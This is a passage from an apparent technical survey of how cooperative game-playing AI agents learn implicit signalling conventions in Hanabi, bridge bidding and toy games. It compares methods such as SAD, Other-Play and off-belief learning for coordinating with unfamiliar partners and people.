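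David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, found other signals when he studied some of the games. A "green" hint that did not point to the newest card seemed to warn the partner not to discard that card, possibly because it was a 5. The program gave such warnings so reliably that when a player did almost anything else, its partner inferred that its own newest card was safe to lose. In one game, a discard made it almost certain that a particular card in the partner's hand was red, although neither player could use this information at the time.

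Wu could explain most of the hints and thought the rest would probably make sense with more examples. He noted that nothing had forced the code to be so regular. A program could have changed what its hints meant every third turn. He also found a late hint that mainly made the partner's belief less accurate. The partner then threw away a useful 4.

This interpretation was easier because BAD computes its beliefs explicitly. Wu could look up what the partner believed before and after a hint, so he could tell that the agents were using a convention even when he had too few cases to state its exact rule. With the light switch, researchers had to infer the meaning from the agents' actions.

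Foerster and colleagues say that taking account of partners' choices left the players with about 40 per cent less uncertainty about the cards, and also that conventions supplied roughly 40 per cent of the information. These are different quantities. Suppose that hints and card counting reduce the uncertainty about a card from 4 bits to 2, and conventions reduce it further to 1.2. Conventions have then removed 40 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, but supplied only 0.8 of the 2.8 bits gained, or 29 per cent. On either reading, someone who knew the rules of Hanabi but not the conventions would miss a large part of what the players told each other.

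### Showing partners the greedy action

BAD needs a lot of computation to track the public belief, and programmers have to build knowledge of the game into the method. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, gets a similar benefit with one extra input. During training, when an agent explores by taking a random action, on their next turn its partners see both that action and the greedy action it would otherwise have taken.

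If Ann's network favours a "red" hint but random exploration makes her discard instead, Ben sees the discard and its effects, and also receives "red hint" as an input. He can learn what Ann's preference for that hint implies about his cards, even though she never gave it. The greedy action depends only on the first part of the formula for P(u | f), so the blurring disappears. After training, the agents stop exploring, so partners already see the greedy action and need no extra input.

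SAD's recurrent network has to build up the equivalent of a belief in its memory because SAD does not calculate one. Researchers therefore lack the explicit record that helped Wu interpret BAD's hints.

In the two-card game, SAD averaged 9.97. For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each method 13 times for each number of players. The table gives the average score of the best agent from each set of 13, under the official rules. The second and third methods both learn a joint Q-value for the team by summing the players' individual Q-values, so the difference between their scores shows what the greedy action contributes.

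| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
| Joint Q-values | 23.96 | 23.99 | 23.79 | 21.80 |
| SAD | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SAD, also trained to predict hidden facts about the game | 24.08 | 23.81 | 23.47 | 22.25 |

The scores for two to five players were the best that learning agents had reached by then. But the greedy action itself made a clear difference only with five players, where it added 1.2 points. With three players it did not help at all. One reason may be that exploration rates ranged from 10 per cent down to almost nothing across the simulated games, so in most of them there was little blurring to remove. The independent Q-learners also scored slightly higher than BAD with two players, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better training in general. (BAD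 still had the most perfect games. Its designers had trained it to score well under the more lenient rules.)

All these agents played with their training partners. When Bard and colleagues combined agents from separate training runs, the teams scored little more than zero. Even with its training partners, SAD scored well below a hand-written program that used a code like the one in the hats riddle and averaged 24.89 points with five players.

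After these results, which were current as of 2019, Lerer and colleagues published a search method called SPARTA in 2020. It starts from an existing policy and simulates the consequences of each available action before choosing one. According to Sokota and colleagues, it tends to improve Hanabi policies significantly. Researchers have continued to test new methods on Hanabi, including one in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) that lets agents send coded messages through their choice of ordinary actions.

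### A reward for improving a partner's belief

BAD and SAD make actions easier to interpret, but the agents still have to discover that being informative helps. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents directly for informative actions. Their method, Policy Belief Learning, uses one network to estimate the partner's private information from the partner's past actions and another to choose actions based on that estimate.

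The two networks take turns learning. First the agents play many games with their current policy, and the belief network learns to predict the private information behind their actions. Then the belief network stays fixed while the policy learns to earn more reward. The new policy uses actions differently, so the belief network has to learn again. Taking turns avoids a problem the agents had in the prisoners riddle, where their partners' behavior changed while they were learning to interpret it.

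In the policy phase, the agent's reward is

r = rₑ + αr_c, with r_c = KL(x ‖ b*) − KL(x ‖ b′).

Here rₑ is the reward from the game and α is a weight. The agent's true private information is x, the partner's belief about it after the action is b′, and b* is the most accurate belief the partner had held up to then. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here measures how far the belief is from the truth. If x is a single fact, the formula reduces to

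r_c = log [b′(x) / b*(x)],

the logarithm of how many times more probable the partner now considers the truth.

Suppose a partner gives the true card a probability of 0.5, and an action raises this to 0.9. The reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the next action misleads the partner and the probability drops to 0.6, the agent loses about 0.58 bits. Raising it back to 0.9 earns no reward, because the partner's belief had already been that accurate. An agent therefore can't gain reward by misleading its partner and then correcting the mistake.

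This reward is positive only if the partner's belief gets closer to the truth, whereas the influence reward that Jaques and colleagues used was positive whenever a partner's behaviour changed in any way. Calculating it requires access to the partner's belief network and the true private information, but only during training.

On the two-card game, Policy Belief Learning came close to the maximum and performed about as well as BAD. Tian and colleagues also tried a weaker form of the reward in a simulated world with three landmarks. Only the agent called Guide knew which landmark was the goal, and only its partner, Listener, had to reach it. Each agent had its own belief network, so Guide used its own to approximate Listener's. With the reward, Guide learned to head for the goal and Listener learned to follow. Without it, Listener ignored Guide and stopped in the middle of the three landmarks.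 Mordatch and Abbeel's agents had also learned to lead their partners, but they learned from gradients that passed through the simulated physics, and Guide had no such gradients.

### Bids that describe a hand

Tian and colleagues' main test was bidding in contract bridge. Four players, in two partnerships, get 13 cards each and bid before they play. A bid consists of a number from 1 to 7 and either a trump suit or "no trumps". It commits the pair to win six tricks plus that number. A trick is a round in which everyone plays one card. Each bid must outrank the one before, and the last becomes the contract. Partners can describe their cards only by bidding, but every bid rules out all lower contracts.

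In the simplified version, the opposing pair always passes. The program scores a contract by dealing the opponents' hands at random 20 times and averaging the number of tricks the bidding pair would win if every player could see all the cards.

The agents' opening bids were easy to interpret. Bridge players measure a hand's strength in high-card points: 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. An average hand has 10 points, or 2.5 in each suit. For each opening bid, the table compares the hands of the agents who made it with what their partners believed about those hands after hearing it.

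| Opening bid | Bidder's points in that suit | Partner's estimate | Bidder's total points | Partner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| One club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| One diamond | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| One heart | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| One spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Three no trumps | – | – | 18.3 | 18.5 |

A pass shows a weak hand, a low bid names a strong suit, and three no trumps shows overall strength. On average, the partner interprets a bid the way the bidder uses it.

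Later bids build on earlier ones. In one deal, North opened with one diamond on 13 points. South, with 18 points spread over all the suits, replied three no trumps. North bid four hearts, South bid six diamonds, and North finished with six no trumps, a commitment to win 12 of the 13 tricks that neither player could have justified from its own cards alone.

This code is much more transparent than "red" for "play your newest card", probably for two reasons. A bid may become the contract, so it is safer to name a strong suit. Also, before the agents began to learn from each other, Tian and colleagues trained their policy to favour contracts that would score well, using only the bidder's own hand. Bids were therefore cues from the start, which training could turn into signals, much like the movements of Quinn's robots.

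To see which parts of the method mattered, Tian and colleagues trained several versions six times each and tested them on 30,000 new deals.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent ignores its partner | Learns faster at first, then levels off. The full method overtakes it after about 400 rounds of learning |
| No reward for informing (α = 0) | Learns faster at first, then falls behind the full method |
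| Belief network trained only once | Worse than the full method |
| Belief uses only the partner's latest bid | Worse than with the whole sequence of bids |

The agents lagged early on because they were still developing a code. The version without the reward eventually did better than the one that ignored its partner, so agents learned to exchange some information even when trained only on the game's score. Adding the reward improved performance further.

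Penetrative Q-learning, a bridge bidding program from 2016, used separate networks for different stages of the bidding and a hand-written rule for choosing the final contract. Tian and colleagues found that it failed when a single network had to handle all the bids, and did much worse without the rule. They left such aids out of their own program because they wanted a general method, although the aids might have raised its score.

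### When informing a partner is a waste

A reward for improving the partner's belief may encourage agents to share information that the task does not need. In bridge, Tian and colleagues' belief network separately estimates whether the partner holds each of the 52 cards, and the reward r_c gives every card equal weight. An agent can earn as much by revealing the two of clubs as by revealing the ace of spades, though the ace usually matters far more to the contract. Every extra bid also raises the contract.

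The problem takes a different form in the two-card game, where the best code and its reverse both reveal player 1's card completely and so receive the same r_c. Only the game's own reward distinguishes them, giving 10 for the best code and 7.5 for its reverse.

Tian and colleagues address this with the weight α, which starts at 5 in the bridge experiment and gradually decreases. Suppose a bid improves the partner's belief by 0.1 but lowers the game reward by 0.2. When α is 5, the bid has a net gain of 5 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training encourages it. Once α has fallen to 1, the same bid has a net loss of 0.1, so training discourages it. The agents first learn to describe their hands, then drop the descriptions that lower the game reward by more than the weighted improvement in the partner's belief.

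This answers the objection only in part. By the time α is low, both partners have adapted to a code that developed when the reward for description was large, and neither can easily change it alone. The full method ended up bidding better than the version without the reward, so the early encouragement did more good than harm in this case. But Tian and colleagues did not compare the decreasing weight with a constant one, so the experiment does not show how much the decrease contributed. Removing the reward also does not guarantee that agents will say only what is useful, since BAD's players had no such reward and still told each other about a red card that neither could use.

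Sokota and colleagues later tested a miniature version of bridge with 12 possible hands, in which bids again both describe a hand and choose the contract. Their program, which searches over public rules like those in BAD, found the best possible policy in 18 of 32 runs. SAD and four other learning methods never found it. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* describes an agent for the full game that learns from examples and self-play, then searches before it bids. The agent outperforms WBridge5, a program that has won several computer bridge world championships.

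## 2020 to 2021: private codes fail with strangers

The Hanabi and bridge agents earned their scores with the partners they had trained with, which does not show whether anyone else could have understood their signals. From 2020, researchers made this a standard test. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs play together without any further learning. For two players, the cross-play score is

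XP(A, B) = ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

A and B are teams from two training runs. A₁ is the first player in team A, and J is the average score of the pair in brackets, so team A's self-play score is J(A₁, A₂). If a team scores much higher in self-play than in cross-play, where its players are paired with players from the other team, its members rely on habits that outsiders do not share.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used this test to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. Several designers each build an agent for the same task. They may agree on a training method but not on a code, and they have no common names for actions or objects, so they can't settle on, say, "the red one". It is as if the prisoners could agree on how each would work out a plan, but not on the plan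 itself.

Ideally, separate designers would each write a program, but researchers usually run one program several times from different random starting points. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this shortcut on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They compared 11 versions of one training method that differed in details such as the type of network. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the shortcut made little difference in this case. However, even partners from other versions had trained in nearly the same way.

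### Hanabi with an unfamiliar partner

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with SAD, three with each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

A mean cross-play score can be much higher than what most pairs achieve. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) trained five agents with another standard method and got a mean cross-play score of 4.02 but a median of 0.12. Most pairs failed almost completely, but a few happened to have compatible codes. Larger teams are less likely to have compatible codes by chance. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) report that agents with self-play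 scores above 24 averaged 15.45 in cross-play with two players, 3.57 with three, and about 0.3 with four or five.

How well an agent plays with a stranger depends on how closely the stranger resembles the agent's training partner. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured how often the stranger and the training partner would choose the same action in the same situation. Across 900 pairings of Hanabi agents, scores rose almost linearly with this rate of agreement, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 depending on the training method.

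People resemble these training partners even less. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play with a published self-play agent. The agent scored 23.99 with itself, 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same program, and an average of 9.15 with people. The teams with people lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games but kept their points, so their average would have been much lower under the official rules. A good cross-play score therefore does not guarantee that people can follow a code, particularly if the agents differ only in their random starting points.

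### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-move game to show exactly why a private code fails, because Hanabi is too large for this purpose. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice can turn on a light bulb or leave it off, with no penalty for either. She can instead end the game for a reward of 1, or remove the wall for a penalty of 5. Bob then sees the bulb, or the animal itself if the wall is gone. The team gains 10 if he names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he names it wrongly. He can also decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5.

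Alice can use "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog, or the reverse. Nothing in the game favours either convention, so each should emerge in about half of training runs.

| What the players do | Average with a trained partner | Average with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses | 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
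| Alice ends the game | 1 | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names what he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |

Using the light is the best choice with a trained partner but the worst with a stranger who guesses. With a stranger, the best choice is to remove the wall. In ten self-play runs, every team learned to use the light, but in cross-play about half the pairings earned 10 and the others lost 10. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), which later tested language models on the game, also treats removing the wall as the best strategy with strangers.

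The light would still be worth using if one convention were common enough. If a fraction p of Bobs read "on" as "cat", an Alice who signals that way earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This exceeds 5 only when p is above three quarters. A modest majority is not enough because each misreading loses 10.

### Training with relabelled partners

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains an agent with partners who have made such arbitrary choices differently. Their main illustration is a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play teams learn to pull one of the nine and receive 1. Agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that both strangers can single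 out, so they can each pull it and receive 0.9.

To find such solutions, Other-Play uses the symmetries of a task, which are ways of swapping labels that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Shuffling the nine equal levers is a symmetry, while swapping one of them with the tenth is not. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a symmetry picked at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. "Pull lever 3" is worth only 1/9 by this measure, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. "Pull the tenth lever" keeps its value of 0.9. In 30 runs, the Other-Play agents all settled on the tenth lever and lost nothing when they changed partners.

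In Cat and Dog, swapping the two animals, along with Bob's two guesses, leaves the rules the same but turns one light convention into the other. Under Other-Play, Bob therefore reads Alice's light signal correctly half the time and backwards half the time, so using the light scores 0 on average. Removing the wall still scores 5.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the labels of the five colours, which gives 120 possible relabellings. Each player gets its own shuffle in each training game, so a hint that Ann gives as "red" may reach Ben as "blue". The hint still tells Ben which of his cards share that colour. However, the players can't rely on a private rule such as "red means play your newest card", because the colour Ben sees changes from game to game. The ranks keep their labels because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game.

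| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The shuffling barely lowered self-play scores, which suggests that Hanabi agents can do nearly as well without giving particular colours private meanings. The prediction task improved cross-play even more, although it was meant to raise self-play scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on the facts and on confident predictions.

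The same 20 people also played with the best Other-Play agent. They averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. Different people played the same 20 decks with each agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two, a result unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.004). The agent often used colour hints to tell a partner to keep a card, or followed a colour hint with a rank hint to make clear which card it meant. Experienced players rarely do this, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to follow.

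### Codes that survive relabelling

Other-Play removes only the private codes that depend on the labels it shuffles. One of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this rule, and a stranger would have no reason to guess it.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that the problem is more than an oversight in one experiment. In their counterexample, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. Neither lever stands out, so they must choose at random in round one. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice in round two, or both switch. Either plan guarantees a second match, so for both the average total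 is

½(1 + 1) + ½(−1 + 0) = 0.5.

After a mismatch, the players choose at random again, which gives an average of 0 for the second round. Repeating and switching after a match score equally under Other-Play, and separate training runs learn either. If a player that repeats is paired with one that switches, a match in round one always leads to a mismatch in round two, and the average score falls to −0.5.

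One remedy is for the designers to agree on a formula that ranks tied policies. Treutlein and colleagues used a network with fixed random weights to assign each policy a number, and agents that chose the policy with the highest number coordinated almost perfectly. The researchers were not satisfied, because agreeing on an arbitrary formula is much like agreeing on an arbitrary code. A preference for simplicity would be a less arbitrary way to choose repeating over switching, but they could not say precisely how to distinguish a general principle from a prearranged detail.

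The gains in Hanabi also depend on the set-up. When Yu and colleagues added Other-Play to three training methods, cross-play scores fell in every case, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 with SAD. Their plain SAD agents had already done far better with strangers than those of Hu and colleagues, so relabelling had less room to improve scores, but the fall itself remains unexplained.

### Reading past actions as if they were random

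Other-Play needs a list of symmetries and cannot remove every private code. Off-belief learning attacks the codes at the point where a receiver interprets an action. An agent treats every past action as the choice of a fixed base policy, π₀, even though its partner is really following the policy under training, π₁. It assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. In the simplest case, π₀ picks among the legal actions at random. In Hanabi, the training works like this:

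1. The program plays many games with π₀ and trains a network to estimate a player's hidden cards from everything that player has observed.
2. It then starts training π₁. Whenever a player is about to act, the program draws an imaginary hand for that player from the belief network. The hand fits what the player has observed, but it need not match the real cards.
3. The program tries the player's action in this imagined game and lets the partner reply according to the current π₁.
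4. The rewards in the imagined game, plus the estimated value of the position it reaches, become the target for ordinary Q-learning.
5. The real game continues with the real cards, and provides the next history.

If the program used the real hand in step 2, π₁ could learn that its partner tends to give a certain hint when the newest card is playable. The imaginary hand prevents this, because the program draws its cards using the odds that would hold if the partner had acted like π₀.

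In symbols, the value of action a to a player who has observed the history h is

Q(a | h) = average over g of [r(g, a) + V₁(g′)].

Here g is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, drawn from the beliefs a player would hold if everyone had followed π₀ so far. The move earns reward r and leads to history g′, and V₁ is the total reward the team can expect from then on if everyone follows π₁.

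Cat and Dog is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose Bob sees the light on. A random Alice turns it on with the same probability, q, whichever animal she sees, so

P(cat | on) = ½q / (½q + ½q) = ½.

A guess is worth 0 on average, so Bob declines and gets 0.5. If Alice has removed the wall, Bob sees the animal and his guess is worth 10, whatever her reason for removing it. Alice knows Bob will respond this way, so to her, either position of the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 5. In all ten runs, agents learned to remove the wall, and they earned 5 with any partner.

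This policy is grounded, meaning it interprets past actions only by their literal content. It can still send signals, as when Alice removes the wall only to inform Bob because she expects him to use what he sees.

An older method, k-level reasoning, also begins with a random policy but assumes that the partner will keep acting randomly. At the first level, Alice expects Bob to ignore what he sees if she removes the wall. Removing it is then worth (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5, or about −4.8, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. In a closely related version that Hu and colleagues tested, higher levels switched directly from ending the game to using arbitrary light codes and never learned to remove the wall.

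### What the theorem guarantees

Off-belief learning turns the Q-values into probabilities with the formula

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | h)/T),

where the sum covers every available action a′ and T, the temperature, controls how often the agent picks actions other than the best. Hu and colleagues prove that for any π₀ and any T above zero, exactly one policy π₁ satisfies these equations. Designers who agree on π₀ and T therefore get compatible agents without agreeing on any code.

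The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, π₀ determines the player's beliefs and the rules determine the rewards, so each action has one possible value and the formula gives one set of probabilities. The values at the move before depend only on these, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. A second theorem says that if π₀ does not depend on private information, as with a random policy, then π₁ approaches the best possible grounded policy as T approaches zero.

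The proof assumes that the game ends within a fixed number of moves and that only one player acts at a time. If two players choose simultaneously between two equal levers, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can make the players take turns and hide each choice until both have moved, but the result may depend on who moves first.

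Off-belief learning may also prevent useful coordination. Muglich and colleagues consider a two-round game with three levers, in which two players score a point each time they pull the same lever. Under Other-Play, players who pull different levers in the first round can both pull the remaining one in the second, for an average score of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 points. In the turn-based version, an off-belief player who moves second assumes that its partner has just pulled a random lever. No lever then looks better than another, so both players keep choosing at random and average 2/3.

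### Adding conventions one level at a time

Ignoring a partner's reasons wastes information. Off-belief learning can recover some of it by repeating the procedure with π₁ as the new base policy. This produces a level 2 policy, which becomes the base for level 3, and so on.

In Hanabi, a level 1 agent gives hints because the facts in them are useful. A level 2 agent interprets hints on that basis, so when it is told that a card is green, it infers that the card is probably worth knowing about, and perhaps playable. A stranger trained through the same levels draws the same inference, because every run builds the meaning from the hint's literal content in the same order. In self-play, "green" might come to mean "playable" by accident in one run and something else in another.

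Hu and colleagues trained four levels, with five runs of each. They also tested them with Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players. Clone Bot learned to imitate people's moves from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*). The table gives average two-player scores under the official rules.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
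|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows that a Hanabi team can score almost 21 points out of 25 using only literal content. When these agents played a card, they knew both its colour and its rank more than 60 per cent of the time. In another 28 per cent of cases they knew only the rank, but the cards the researchers inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. The next three levels added about three points, and the agents increasingly played cards they knew less about. At every level, agents did almost as well with strangers as with themselves.

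The hierarchy builds on the literal meaning of signals, but the light bulb has none. A level 1 Alice always removes the wall, apart from rare errors that are equally likely with either animal. A level 2 Bob who sees the light on should therefore still think a cat and a dog equally likely. In practice, runs of the Cat and Dog game diverged at higher levels, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in situations that seldom occur. Very little noise is needed, because Bob does better to guess than to decline as soon as he thinks one animal is more than 52.5 per cent likely, and once he guesses, Alice has a reason to signal. A small error in estimating a rare event can start an arbitrary code, much as chance patterns do in self-play.

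Off-belief learning also needs a simulator that can restart the game from an imagined hand, which K-level reasoning doesn't require. Cui and colleagues greatly improved K-level reasoning by training all the levels at once instead of one after another, and by adding an agent that learns to play well with every level. They report that the result matches or beats off-belief learning on several measures.

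### Two senses of "grounded"

"Grounded" has an older meaning in discussions of language and AI. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. A dictionary explains words only by other words, so it doesn't help someone who knows none of them. Harnad argued that some symbols must be connected to things in the world through the machine's own senses, so that it can pick out what they stand for. In off-belief learning, "grounded" concerns whether an action gives any evidence to a partner who ignores the actor's reasons.

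The two questions have different answers for the light bulb. Its state is physical, and both players can see it. In a trained team, Alice turns it on when she sees a cat, and Bob then acts as he would if he saw a cat himself. Her observation connects the light to something in the world, which partly meets Harnad's requirement. The code is arbitrary, but that doesn't count against it, since the word "cat" is just as arbitrary. The connection is weak, though, because the "animal" is a single bit of input and, when Alice uses the light, Bob never gets to compare it with what she saw.

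Taken literally, the same lit bulb shows Bob only that Alice turned it on. Bob can see the bulb because it is physical, but it is not evidence about the animal. The missing wall is, because Bob sees the cat regardless of why Alice removed the wall. In Hanabi, a hint of "red" is grounded in both ways when it means that certain cards are red, since the rules forbid false hints. If the team also uses the hint to mean "play your newest card", that second meaning is not part of its literal content.

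The switch riddle is like Cat and Dog without the option of removing the wall. If three prisoners assumed that earlier visitors had set the switch at random, they would learn nothing from it about how many people had come, and would have to fall back on something like the "tell on the last day" rule. Higher levels would not help, because level 1 prisoners give the switch no meaning for level 2 to build on, so a code for it has to come from accident or agreement.

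### Later work on symmetries

Other-Play requires someone to list the symmetries of the task. Muglich and colleagues had agents learn relabellings themselves and used a looser definition of symmetry. A relabelling counts as a symmetry if it turns the best policies into other policies that score equally well, even if it changes the details of the rules. In one of their examples, two actions lead through different situations to the same total reward, so the agents may swap them.

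For each Hanabi agent, the researchers first trained six self-play policies. They then swapped pairs of actions at random and trained a network to alter the policies' observations so that the policies still scored well after the swap. They kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them for Other-Play. The average cross-play score was 21.64 with these relabellings, 8.61 when the researchers instead supplied all 120 colour shuffles, and 4.02 with neither. The self-play score stayed at 23.74.

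The method did less well in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28, so the gap narrowed mostly because agents did worse with the partners they had trained with. The method also leaves the two-lever game unsolved, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

Forkel and colleagues got even better results in Hanabi by raising one setting in a standard method, the entropy bonus, which is a small reward for keeping actions unpredictable during training. They prove that for policies stored as tables and trained with exact gradients, a large enough bonus makes training reach the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the task. After training, the agents take the most probable action under their policy. In two-player Hanabi,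 raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play hardly changed. Their own version of off-belief learning reached 24.30 and took about six times as long to train.

These agents score well above the 20.92 that level 1 achieved with literal content, so they almost certainly read more into one another's actions than the rules reveal. Agents from separate runs still interpret actions in compatible ways, which shows that a strong code in Hanabi does not have to be private.

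The drawback of a large bonus for being unpredictable is that agents learn with unreliable partners. Forkel and colleagues varied the penalty for removing the wall in Cat and Dog. When the penalty was 3, agents trained with a large bonus learned to remove the wall. When it was 8, they ended the game for a reward of 1, although removing the wall and naming the animal would have earned 2. If Bob names the animal he sees correctly with probability q, removing the wall is better than ending the game only when q is above 0.7 for a penalty of 3, or above 0.95 for a penalty of 8. A Bob trained with a large bonus will not be right 95% of the time.

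### People do have conventions

All these methods try to make agents coordinate without arbitrary agreements, but people rely on such agreements all the time, and on names and places that stand out, like Grand Central Station. Zero-shot coordination excludes such shared labels by definition. If more than three quarters of people took a lit bulb to mean the same animal, an agent that always removed the wall would lose 5 points to share information it could have sent with the bulb without a penalty.

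The higher levels of off-belief learning partly address this problem. They restore the conventions that follow from sensible play, and average scores with Clone Bot rose from 13.56 at level 1 to 16.76 at level 4. Level 4 was also the closest of the four levels to Clone Bot in how much it knew about the cards it played. Most of the improvement came with level 2, however, and levels 3 and 4 together added only 0.73 points.

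Extra levels can also lower an agent's scores with a particular partner. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with two others, one that mainly used colour hints to say which card to play and one that mainly used rank hints. Between levels 2 and 4, scores with the colour agent rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while scores with the rank agent fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Even if every run reaches the same conventions in the same order, a stranger may use different ones.

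Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses important parts of human coordination. People choose discards that their partners can easily predict, for instance, and they adapt to each other and invent conventions in the middle of a game. An off-belief agent, however, settles how to interpret its partner's actions before they meet. A person who had twice seen Alice use the light and then seen the animal would probably know what the light meant the third time.

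## 2021 to 2025: codes designed into ordinary actions

Agents that will only ever play with each other can rely on a prearranged code, unlike agents that will meet strangers. Their designers may supply some or all of the code, much as the prisoners in the riddles agree on theirs the night before. The designers decide which actions carry messages and how to combine them, while the agents learn when to send a message and, in some methods, what each message means.

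### One hint for every partner

The idea came from people who wrote Hanabi strategies by hand. In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015) based two five-player strategies on a version of the hats riddle with eight colours, numbered 0 to 7. The first speaker adds up the numbers of the other players' hats, divides by 8 and announces the remainder. Each listener adds up the hats they can see, except the speaker's, and subtracts the total from the announced number. The remainder when the result is divided by 8 is their own colour. With two colours, this is the parity code.

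In Hanabi, a player's hand replaces the hat. The player giving a hint can choose any of four partners and name either a colour or a rank, which makes eight kinds of hint. All eight are always available, because every hand contains at least one colour and one rank. In the simpler strategy, each number from 0 to 7 stands for a recommendation to play or discard one of the four cards in a hand. Players use a fixed list of priorities to choose the number for each hand, so everyone who can see the hand gives it the same number.

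A three-player game has only four kinds of hint, which is enough for a small version. Ann is about to give a hint, Ben plays next and Cal plays after him.

| Number | Ann's hint | Recommendation for a hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A rank, to Ben | Discard the oldest card |
| 1 | A rank, to Cal | Discard the newest card |
| 2 | A colour, to Ben | Play the oldest card |
| 3 | A colour, to Cal | Play the newest card |

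Suppose Ben should play his newest card (3) and Cal his oldest (2). The sum is 5, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so Ann gives Cal a rank hint. She can choose any rank, and she tells him which of his cards are 4s. Ben sees that Cal's number is 2 and calculates 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 4, so he plays his newest card. Cal saw that Ben's number was 3 and calculates 1 − 3 = −2, which is equivalent to 2, so he plays his oldest. Ann uses one token to get two cards played, and Ben learns what to play from a hint about Cal's cards.

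The saving grows with team size. With five players, a choice among eight kinds of hint carries three bits, and each of the four listeners gets three bits about their own hand because they can already see the other three listeners' hands.

Recommendations can go out of date. If a hint leads two players to each play a red 2, the second play fails. If someone else has played a card since the hint, players therefore follow their recommendation only if the team has made fewer than two errors. In a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points.

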